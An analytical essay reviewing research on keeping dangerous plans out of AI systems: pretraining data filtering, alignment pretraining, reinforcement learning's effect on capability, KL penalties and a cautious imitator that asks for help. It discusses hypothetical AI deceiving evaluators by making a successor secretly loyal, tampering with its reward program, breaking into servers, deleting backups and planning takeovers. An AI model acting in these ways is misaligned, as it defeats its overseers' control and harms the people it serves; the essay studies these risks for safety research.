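O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology, then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further review. The stronger of their two filters deleted the rest. The weaker one did the same except in the last stage of training, where it sent flagged documents to a classifier, a small network trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. This roughly halved deletions at that stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

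A filter for coups might search for "junta" and "putsch". Searching for "coup" would also flag theatre reviews that praise a casting coup, though a classifier could recognise those as harmless. A biography of Charles de Gaulle that spends two pages on the generals' putsch of 1961 is harder to handle, because deleting the book loses a lot of harmless history and keeping it leaves a description of a coup in the data. O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little. Even so, a filter that caught 99.9% of a million documents about coups would miss a thousand.

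### Removing facts about biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the questions were easy to guess, and a model that always chose the longest of the four answers would have got 46% right. The researchers therefore left out questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and those trained on filtered text did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they scored about as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

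The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the missing biology. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much for a determined attacker. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to produce.

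The protection was much weaker when the models were given the facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models each summary along with its question. The filtered models did well, so they could still understand and use biology that was supplied to them. An imitation learner with web search could find it for itself. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of the subject stopped the models from using the summaries, but no defence worked when the researchers combined the summaries with fine-tuning.

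Filtering therefore reduced the models' capacity by removing facts, and the reduction persisted through a good deal of later training. The questions measured only factual knowledge, not whether the models still had the concept of a biological weapon or how likely they were to help someone build one.

### Why a skill is harder to remove than a fact

If a developer deletes every document that contains the six-digit combination to a safe, a model has one chance in a million of guessing it, however capable it is. But if she deletes every document that contains the sum 47 + 38, a model that has learned to add from other sums will still answer 85, because training on those sums rewarded learning addition.

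Much of the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed from the data, such as which mutations change how a virus spreads, is hard to deduce without experiments, and relatively few documents report those experiments. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge of this kind, which comes from a small part of the data, but not for broad tendencies such as writing abusive text.

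Planning is a general skill, like addition. Recipes, building schedules, histories of wars and detective novels all show people choosing steps towards a goal, and a routine that helps to predict one of them may help to predict the others. Deleting texts about coups would barely reduce the benefit of learning such a routine. To remove that benefit, the developer would have to delete most writing about people acting on purpose.

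Planning a coup also requires facts that are as hard to guess as the combination, such as which officers the president trusts and who commands the garrison in the capital. These facts differ between countries and change every few years, so a planner would have to look them up even after reading every memoir about a coup. The developer's filter would therefore remove a general method that a reader might reconstruct, while an imitator with tools could still look for the current facts.

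The comparison with addition depends on a network learning a planning routine from recipes that is general enough to work for coups. Hanna and Ameisen found different look-ahead mechanisms for different tasks in the models they studied. If larger networks also plan differently in each field, deleting every example of one kind of plan might remove more of the ability to make such plans than I have suggested.

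In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used "unlearning", which is training meant to remove something a model has learned, to suppress a well-known algorithm (a step-by-step method for solving a type of problem). They then asked the model to work out the algorithm from its remaining knowledge. The models failed to recover nearly half of the algorithms, and those they did recover tended to be simple in structure or in their main idea. Even without unlearning, stopping a model from writing an algorithm's name reduced the recovery rate by 19–39%. This suggests that much of what looks like reasoning towards the algorithm depends on recalling it.

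Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent, because unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm behind. But O'Brien and colleagues note that unlearning can also damage other abilities, so a model might fail because it has lost another ability it needed. The result is still some evidence for filtering. A model might work out the simple idea behind a coup and still be unable to reconstruct a more complicated plan.

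### Models that have read nothing recent

Another way to keep an idea out of the data is to use only text written before anyone had the idea. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They tested whether models trained on such text could write Python, a programming language that first appeared in 1991. The prompts included a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem.

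Every correct answer from these models was a one-line program or a small change to an example. One prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Matching models trained on the modern web did far better, but the historical models did improve slowly as they got larger. General skills and a few examples had given them a very limited ability to program, even though programming was absent from their training.

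Levine and colleagues also propose the harder test of whether historical models can independently arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

Any such test depends on keeping later knowledge out, which is difficult even when the only criterion is a date. Old books often come with modern introductions and footnotes, and some files carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered for anachronisms, but their model still contains knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* describes another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". For the 1913 model itself, researchers removed library stamps and web addresses from the data. When they later trained it to follow instructions, they allowed only answers built from the words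 of an old source text, plus a short list of common words such as "the". According to its page, a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, was built from a strictly pre-1900 version because the standard version had been trained on some later text.

It is also difficult to check whether a filter has worked. The 1913 model's surprise was higher for events after its cut-off than for earlier ones, while a modern model's surprise stayed comparatively flat. This is weak evidence that no later text leaked in. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off, found that surprise also rose for later years in other models of older text, including one whose training collection contained the test text. The measure reflects how much training text a model had about each year, so a small leak may not show up. Similarly, if a developer deleted the texts on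 coups, her model might show high surprise at a story about a coup and still have learned the method from a few documents that the filter missed.

### Removing stories about dangerous AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether text about dangerous AI makes a model predict that AI systems will misbehave, by removing such text or adding more of it. Its models are the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents, and deleted text about AI in general and about sinister non-human minds, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two other models were trained on ordinary text plus roughly 1% of machine-written documents. One model's added documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

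The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while hiding this from the people who evaluate it. The machine-written documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

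| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% don't show a clear preference for misbehaviour. The filtered model did better, but it still chose the bad action in nearly a third of the first group, so removing a behaviour from the descriptions of AI did not bring its probability close to zero. The filtered model had read very little about AI misbehaviour, so it was either guessing or drawing on something else, such as how people act when somebody is about to replace them.

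Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect persisted after the models were trained to follow instructions and to prefer better answers. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action on 34% of the first group of questions, while the one trained with added good examples chose it on 9%. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. But adding such stories late in pretraining caused a lasting increase in misbehaviour.

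These results measure which action the model predicts an AI assistant will take. Filtering made little difference to general ability. After the later training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests and the unfiltered one 49%. The researchers did not test whether either model could plan a takeover, and models this small could not have carried out a long task anyway.

### How toxic text can make a model less toxic

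Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a similar pattern with abusive language. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. With more 4chan text, the models became more abusive but also better at recognising abuse, and a simple classifier could more accurately detect toxicity from their internal activity.

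The proposed explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has separate directions for, so some concepts must share directions. In a toy network, concepts that were rare in the data overlapped more with others. If a model has seen little abusive text, turning down its "toxicity" direction may therefore turn down unrelated concepts too. Training on more abusive text may lead the model to represent toxicity more separately, which would make it easier to suppress.

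The team tried several ways of suppressing toxicity, including *steering*, which shifted the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it wrote. The table gives an automatic toxicity score from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of prompts about various social groups.

| Method | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
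| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Strong steering made the second model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering made both models slightly worse, by almost the same amount, so it is the fairer comparison. Adding 4chan text beyond 10% made steering less effective again, though the models were still less toxic than the one trained only on clean text.

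The model's concept of toxicity became sharper, and its tendency to be toxic increased until somebody suppressed it. The benefit lasted through both kinds of fine-tuning, though it was small for one of them. But toxicity is an unusually favourable case, because being abusive takes little skill or knowledge. Text that gave a model a clearer concept of a coup might also make it better at planning one, and that ability would still be there if somebody later removed the suppression.

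### Is a model safer if it doesn't know what a coup is?

Filtering doesn't depend on the model refusing. A model trained to refuse may still have learned the forbidden answer, so an attacker only needs a prompt that gets around the refusal, or to fine-tune the refusal away. If the model never learned the answer, neither method is enough by itself. Filtering is therefore especially useful for models that anyone can download and modify. It also helps against an imitator that misbehaves unprompted, because the imitator would lack facts that its plan required. Many takeover scenarios involve an engineered virus, for example, and filtering seems able to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. The imitator would then have to look the facts up, which somebody might notice, or find a different plan.

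But a model with no concept of a coup may unknowingly help with one. Suppose an officer asks it to move all of a loyal battalion's leave to one weekend, find the quickest road from a barracks to the television station, and draft a calm announcement that the army has restored order. Someone who knew about coups would be suspicious by the third request, but a model that had never read about one might treat all three as ordinary office work. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests a similar reason for the filtered model's modest results. The documents about well-behaved AI often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered model had seen almost no AI systems facing such choices.

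This objection applies mainly to models that have had further training. A pure predictor that recognises a coup predicts what people would do next instead of refusing to help, and in most stories about coups the plotters carry on. Learning about coups makes a system safer only if later training, or a separate monitor, uses what was learned to stop the system from helping.

Developers can treat different kinds of material differently. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests keeping discussions of misbehaviour, with added context and good examples, while removing especially harmful material. It also mentions detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model infer when somebody is watching. A developer could also remove material about coups from the training data, then give the model a short description of them when it checks a request. The biology results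 suggest that a filtered model could use this description, but also that it could use instructions from somebody who wanted help with a coup.

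## Does further training create dangerous planning or draw out what prediction already learned?

Filtering changes what a base model learns, but developers usually train it further before release. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a routine stage in building modern language models. The leading systems of 2026 are therefore not the pure imitation learners that Cohen and Hutter defend.

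Suppose an agent trained in this way breaks into a server that nobody asked it to touch. This is evidence against pure predictors only if the base model could already plan the break-in. If it could, prediction had produced the ability, and reinforcement learning only made the agent more likely to use it. If reinforcement learning taught the agent to plan break-ins, the incident doesn't affect the argument from absence. We can't tell which happened from a report of what the finished agent did. Researchers have instead compared models after reinforcement learning with their base models, mostly on maths problems.

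### Counting successes over many attempts

In a typical set-up, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks them. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A common method called GRPO then gives each answer $i$ in the group a training signal

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r$ stands for the rewards and std for their standard deviation. A positive signal makes the model likelier to write that answer again, and a negative one makes it less likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Training of this kind can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally, which is a reason to doubt that it adds new abilities.

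Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after training it solves one 80% of the time and the other never. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

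| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

With 256 attempts, we can see that the trained model has learned nothing new and can no longer solve a problem that the base model could. It looks far more able than the base model when each gets only one attempt.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on olympiad-level maths and tested it on 821 problems it had not trained on.

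| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also compared a base model and its trained version on the 30 problems of a 2024 American maths competition. Given many attempts, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. They conclude that current reinforcement learning doesn't give models new ways of reasoning.

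A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest competition problems. When they left out one unclear case, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for five out of six problems.

The results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. On an easier set of maths problems, the models trained with each of six methods all slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts, scoring 96.4% to 97.4% against its 96.2%. A fairer reading is that a short period of training barely changed the range of problems the model could solve, and that longer training narrowed it.

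Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to check how likely the base model thought the trained model's answers were. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives to each successive word. The base model gave the trained model's answers about as much probability as its own more typical answers. However, the researchers checked only two problems, and perplexity can be low even when one crucial word is very unlikely. Suppose an agent's 1,000-word plan contains one word that commits it to breaking the law, and the base model gives that word a probability of one in a million. This raises the perplexity of the whole plan by only about 1.4%. Low perplexity therefore doesn't show that the base model would have taken the dangerous step.

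Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about selection. They took 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next word, but got right after reinforcement learning. When the original model tried each problem 64 times, it succeeded on 23.5% of attempts and solved every problem at least once.

In another small model, much of the early improvement came from how it formatted its answers. The strict test accepted only answers inside a particular wrapper. A short period of training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, mainly because the model used the wrapper much more often. Du and colleagues got 19.2% without this training, by turning up the internal features it had strengthened. But longer training did seem to improve the model's reasoning. After another 2,000 steps, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers in any format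 counted.

### Evidence that training adds abilities

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile such findings. It argues that early training favours answers that already work, which may narrow a model's range, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it. Yue and colleagues saw only narrowing over 450 steps, which fits this account if 450 steps is still early.

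The best evidence that further training can create a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). An instruction-trained model with 4 billion parameters solved no problems in one family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail 128 times in a row about 88% of the time, so bad luck could easily explain failure on one puzzle, but it is a much less likely explanation for failure on the whole family. Rewarding only complete solutions would have given this model very little to learn from, so how its designers staged the training probably mattered a great deal.

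Agents that use tools may also gain more from further training than models that only write answers. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained two copies of a model to answer questions with a search tool, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating expert solutions to the same 200 problems. Some questions needed two searches in order. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who directed the film. Zhai and colleagues then gave each model 64 attempts at each test problem, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each model solved at least once.

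| Kind of problem | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, with no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do. On the questions with dependent searches, the agent gained five problems and lost one after this training. This is weak evidence, because six tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The difference between the two training methods is more convincing. Of the ten problems in the same set that only one of the two agents could solve, the one trained by reinforcement learning solved nine and the imitator solved one.

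Even here, selection seems to explain much of the improvement. Zhai and colleagues found that training shifted the agent towards strategies it already had, and improved its use of the information it found more than its choice of what to search for. The starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about base models.

Imitation can also add abilities if the demonstrator is good enough. Yue and colleagues examined a model trained to predict the written reasoning of a stronger AI, DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they allowed. The argument from absence is about human data, but DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned by reinforcement learning. If such systems develop plans that no human would make, and their writing enters the training data, a pure predictor could learn those plans by imitation.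 Cohen and Hutter's argument would not cover that predictor, because it would not be imitating humans.

### Why selection can be enough

Reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities a model already has, but this selection can turn a dangerous plan that almost never works into one that sometimes does. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, and the base model gets each one right 2% of the time. It would complete the whole plan about once in $10^{34}$ attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 80%, the agent completes the plan about 1.2% of the time, without having learned any step that the base model couldn't do.

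The many-attempts measure also overstates the base model's ability at dangerous tasks. It counts a maths problem as solved if at least one of 256 answers is correct, because a program can throw away the rest. An agent trying to get into a bank's network can't discard its failures so easily, since each may alert the bank. The base model's score at one attempt is therefore a better guide to what it would do without further training, while its score at 256 attempts is a guide to what training could draw out of it.

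If the base model occasionally solves a problem, it already has some capacity to do so, and training changes how likely it is to use that capacity. The maths experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that a predictor must lack any ability it rarely shows, but they don't test whether reinforcement learning creates an aim. Unlike training on stored text, reinforcement learning can reward an agent for changing what happens next in the world, so an agent could acquire a new aim while using only skills it already had.

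### A penalty for straying from the predictor

Developers often try to keep the human character of the base model during reinforcement learning by penalising the agent for departing from the base model's predictions. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the base model gives to an output $x$, and $\pi(x)$ the probability that the agent gives to it. Training then tries to maximise

$$J = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

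where $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It measures how much evidence an observer would get, on average, that the agent rather than the base model was producing the outputs. Because it uses natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the agent that does best under this penalty. It multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward:

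$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the base model gives a probability of one in a million to a trick, such as tampering with the program that awards the reward. All other outputs earn the same ordinary reward, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Extra reward from the trick | How often the best agent uses it |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
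| 10 | 2.2% |
| 15 | 77% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

The penalty restrains the agent when the trick earns slightly more reward than honest work, but has little effect when it earns much more. Only outputs with a base probability of exactly zero remain impossible regardless of reward.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful predictor can't give zero probability to simple behaviour just because it has never seen it. Their proof uses what is in effect the switching planner discussed earlier. Here it agrees with an ordinary explanation of how people behave until some event $E$ happens for the first time, and from then on pursues reward almost as well as possible. Its extra length is at most

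$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d$$

bits, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. $U$ is the measure of success, which can be as simple as adding up rewards. The term $v\xi$ is a number that combines how much reward the agent must get with how probable the predictor found its history so far. The constant $d$ covers a small program that searches for good actions.

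An ideal Bayesian predictor must therefore keep at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ as much weight on the switching explanation as on the original. If $\Delta$ is 30, a pure imitator would follow the switching explanation in roughly one run out of a billion. But a reinforcement learning agent can follow it every time, for a total penalty of about 30 bits, or 21 nats.

The agent incurs most of this penalty at the start, because a predictor adjusts to what has just happened. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages and earns the most by leaving them all blank. If the base model always gave a blank message a probability of 1%, each would add 4.6 nats to the penalty, for a total of about 4,600. But if the base model gives the first three a probability of 1% and each later one 99%, each later one adds only 0.01 nats, and the total is about 24. A limit on the average penalty per word could easily allow this,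 so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

More training data doesn't solve the problem. The bound on the penalty doesn't depend on how much data the predictor has seen. More data only makes a simple event less likely to be unprecedented, so $K(E)$ grows. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

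An agent close to the imitator also isn't necessarily close to the human. Suppose a technician would never delete the firm's backups, but an imitator that is unsure how she behaves gives deletion a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet it deletes the backups one time in a hundred. Cohen and colleagues propose that the base model be a more cautious imitation learner that asks for help when it is uncertain.

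### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a base model. In each 256-token conversation, an agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. Another network scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead of a KL penalty.

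With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so a long exchange of silences collected a steady reward. The agents used much of their budget at the start to establish the pattern, after which Mixtral predicted that it would continue. They also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more silent turns. With 10 nats, the agents also moved toward silence but sustained it less reliably. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher's above the 20-nat agents' 88.7% of the time, and above the 10-nat agents' 84.7% of the time.

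If an agent may diverge from its base model by up to 10 nats, it can always do something that the base model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in even one real conversation in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, Mixtral gave this simple behaviour a higher probability than people's conduct justified. This is direct evidence about a pure predictor, because the agent could stay silent within the limit only if Mixtral already gave silence enough probability.

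The evidence doesn't extend easily to takeover. Saying nothing takes no planning, so any network can do it. Maximising reward is also short to describe, but working out how to do it would be too slow for a real network, as with Krueger's unlimited planner. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't confirm that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, and that the systems they tested are too weak to show the failure their theorem describes. In a real network, we should expect the penalty to fail first against tricks that are easy to carry out, and to become less reliable against elaborate plans as the network gets better at making them.

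### Can imitation copy months of learning?

A takeover plan might take months to carry out, and the planner would have to learn along the way, perhaps how a new security system works or why an earlier attempt failed. In a 2025 online discussion of a proposal for building safe AI by imitating people, the proposal's author and a critic disagreed about whether a pure imitator could learn in this way.

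The critic thought imitation could capture a person at one moment, but not how that person figures out new things over weeks and months. Base models are strong in areas that people already understand. They can learn from the text in their context window, but their parameters stay fixed while they work, and the critic considered this a poor substitute for human learning. The author replied that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too.

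The critic proposed a test based on AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Suppose we train AlphaZero from scratch to a grandmaster's rating of 2500, record every stage of its improvement, and then train an ordinary network to predict each stage from the one before. The critic was confident that this network could not continue the process to 3500, far beyond any human player, without further changes to its parameters. AlphaZero improves by searching through thousands of positions for each move and adjusting millions of parameters after its games, and a network trained only on the results would have to reproduce all of this internally.

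Another participant thought that a language model could write the process out instead of doing it internally. A Go board has 361 points, so the model could record a position and a value for each point in several hundred tokens, and fit about 200 positions into its context. It could write down some promising moves, imagine the replies, and correct its estimates. It would then train on the corrected estimates and start again. The critic had no particular objection, but pointed out that this includes a step that updates the parameters, which pure imitation lacked.

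The author at first took the AlphaZero test to be about present methods and agreed that it would fail. The author thought a future imitation learner could succeed if it had access to the game and could play about as many games as AlphaZero does. The author also accepted that a system would need a very good method of continual learning before it could learn to imitate another person's continual learning, but saw no reason in principle why imitation couldn't be the only objective once the system had such a method. The developer could define a broad family of learning methods and use a person's behaviour over time to find the one that matches how that person learns.

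The critic mainly worried about what developers would do if a pure imitator could not keep learning. They could start with an imitator and add another way of learning, such as reinforcement learning, but then the argument that pure imitation is safe would no longer apply. Suppose people play Pac-Man and are always kind to the ghosts. A program that imitates them will be kind too, but if it then keeps learning from the score, it will soon stop.

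If the critic is right, a pure imitator is unlikely to manage a long takeover, because it couldn't learn enough along the way. This supports Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, whether or not the imitator would be willing to try. The limitation also gives developers a strong incentive to build something other than a pure imitator. An imitator could partly overcome it by writing down what it finds out and reading the notes later. Notes help more with facts and instructions than with skills that take practice, so how much they would help depends on the plan.

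If the author is right, the imitator could learn as a person would and so acquire knowledge missing from its training data, including how to take over. Its safety would then depend on whether it also copied how people's aims change or stay the same as they learn. The author was cautious about how far this could go. Asked why not run a million fast copies of a single imitated person, the author answered that imitating somebody faithfully for 1,000 years might be hard, because nobody has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right prediction would be.

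## Can a learner be built that reliably avoids actions its demonstrator would not take?

An ordinary imitator has to choose an action even when it is unsure what its demonstrator would do. Cohen et al. designed an imitator that can let the demonstrator choose instead. Earlier formal work assumed a world that restarts after each attempt, but this imitator has to act in a world that never restarts, which is the relevant case for takeover. It also never stops learning, so a deceptive agent inside it can't just wait for training to end.

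### One round of the algorithm

The imitator starts with a list of possible explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour, each with a starting weight. At every step it does the following:

1. It ranks the explanations by posterior weight. It keeps an explanation only if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that explanation and all those ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept explanation gives it.
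3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.
4. If it asked, it updates the weights according to what the demonstrator chose.

If $K$ is the set of kept explanations and $P_k(a)$ is the probability that explanation $k$ gives to action $a$, the imitator takes action $a$ by itself with probability $p(a)$ and asks with probability $\theta$, where

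$$p(a) = \min_{k \in K} P_k(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a p(a).$$

Suppose the imitator is learning from an office technician. The disk is full, and she can either archive the old backups or delete them.

| Explanation | Weight | Archive | Delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She always archives | 0.60 | 100% | 0% |
| She usually archives | 0.37 | 80% | 20% |
| She usually deletes | 0.03 | 10% | 90% |
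| Lowest probability | | 10% | 0% |

If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the imitator keeps all three explanations. It archives the backups by itself 10% of the time, asks the technician the other 90%, and never deletes the backups by itself. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the explanations and delete the backups about 10% of the time.

Suppose the imitator asks and she archives the backups. The weight of "she usually deletes" falls to about 0.3%, which is too low to keep. The next time the disk is full, the imitator archives by itself 80% of the time and asks 20% of the time. If she had deleted the backups, "she always archives" would have lost all its weight, and the imitator would delete by itself 20% of the time. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator more cautious, because it also keeps explanations that are less likely and so asks more often.

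Only the technician's choices change the weights, so the imitator can't become more confident in an explanation by acting on it, the way Branwen's HQU did when it took its own behaviour as evidence that it was Clippy.

The method also handles a switching planner, which behaves like a human only where data exists. The switching planner does no harm while it agrees with the correct explanation. If it then predicts a seizure of power that has zero probability under the correct explanation, the lowest probability for that action across the explanations the imitator keeps is zero, so the imitator won't take it without asking. This protection works only if the imitator keeps the correct explanation.

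### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen et al. assume that the correct explanation is on the imitator's list, with some starting weight $w$. They accept that this assumption, called realizability, will often fail in practice. They also need $\alpha$ to be well below $w$. The probability that the imitator always keeps the correct explanation is then at least $1 - \alpha/w$. If $w$ is 0.1, this probability is at least 90% when $\alpha$ is 0.01 and at least 99% when $\alpha$ is 0.001.

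The theorem about questions limits the expected sum of the cubes of $\theta_t$, the probability of asking at step $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, questions must become rare, but they need not stop. For example, if $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and about 20,000 in the first hundred million.

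The theorem about disasters also assumes *fairness*, meaning that an action has the same consequences whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. While the imitator keeps the correct explanation, it is never more likely to take an action without asking than the demonstrator would be to take it. If the imitator asks with probability $\theta$, the total probability of any action, including when it asks, is at most $1 + \theta$ times what it would be under the demonstrator. If the imitator had a 20% chance of asking at each of ten steps and never asked otherwise, these factors would multiply to $1.2^{10}$, or about 6. A disaster that the demonstrator would cause once in a million times would then happen at most about six times in a million.

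The general result is weaker, because the limit on questions holds only on average. A disaster might happen mainly in those rare cases where the imitator keeps asking for an unusually long time. Let $q$ be the probability that the demonstrator, acting throughout, would cause a disaster within $t$ steps. Let $p$ be the probability that the disaster happens with the imitator in charge while it keeps the correct explanation. The proof gives

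$$q \ge p\,e^{-(t^2 s/p)^{1/3}}.$$

If $q$ is zero, so is $p$. As $q$ shrinks, $p$ must eventually shrink too, but it may do so extremely slowly. With two actions, $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, $s$ is about 500 million. To guarantee that $p$ is below 1% over 1,000 steps, $q$ would have to be below about $10^{-160,000}$. Nobody could establish that a real person is so unlikely to do something, so the theorem gives no useful number for a practical system.

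The method seems to work much better than this bound suggests. Cohen et al. simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients according to four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million possible explanations of the agent's choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, about 4% of the roughly 12,300 requests, and no client ever left. If all the explanations started with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes would be about $10^{50}$, while the actual figure can't have been much above 487. But the simulation satisfied every assumption, and none of the possible explanations was a schemer.

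Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would limit only what the imitator does. Its list can include planners with superhuman skill and goals of their own, and it has to run the ones it keeps to get their predictions. The imitator may therefore have the concept of a takeover, the ability to plan one, and even parts with a dangerous aim. The method stops those parts from making a takeover much more likely than it would be with the demonstrator in charge, so it is reassuring only if the demonstrator would not seize control.

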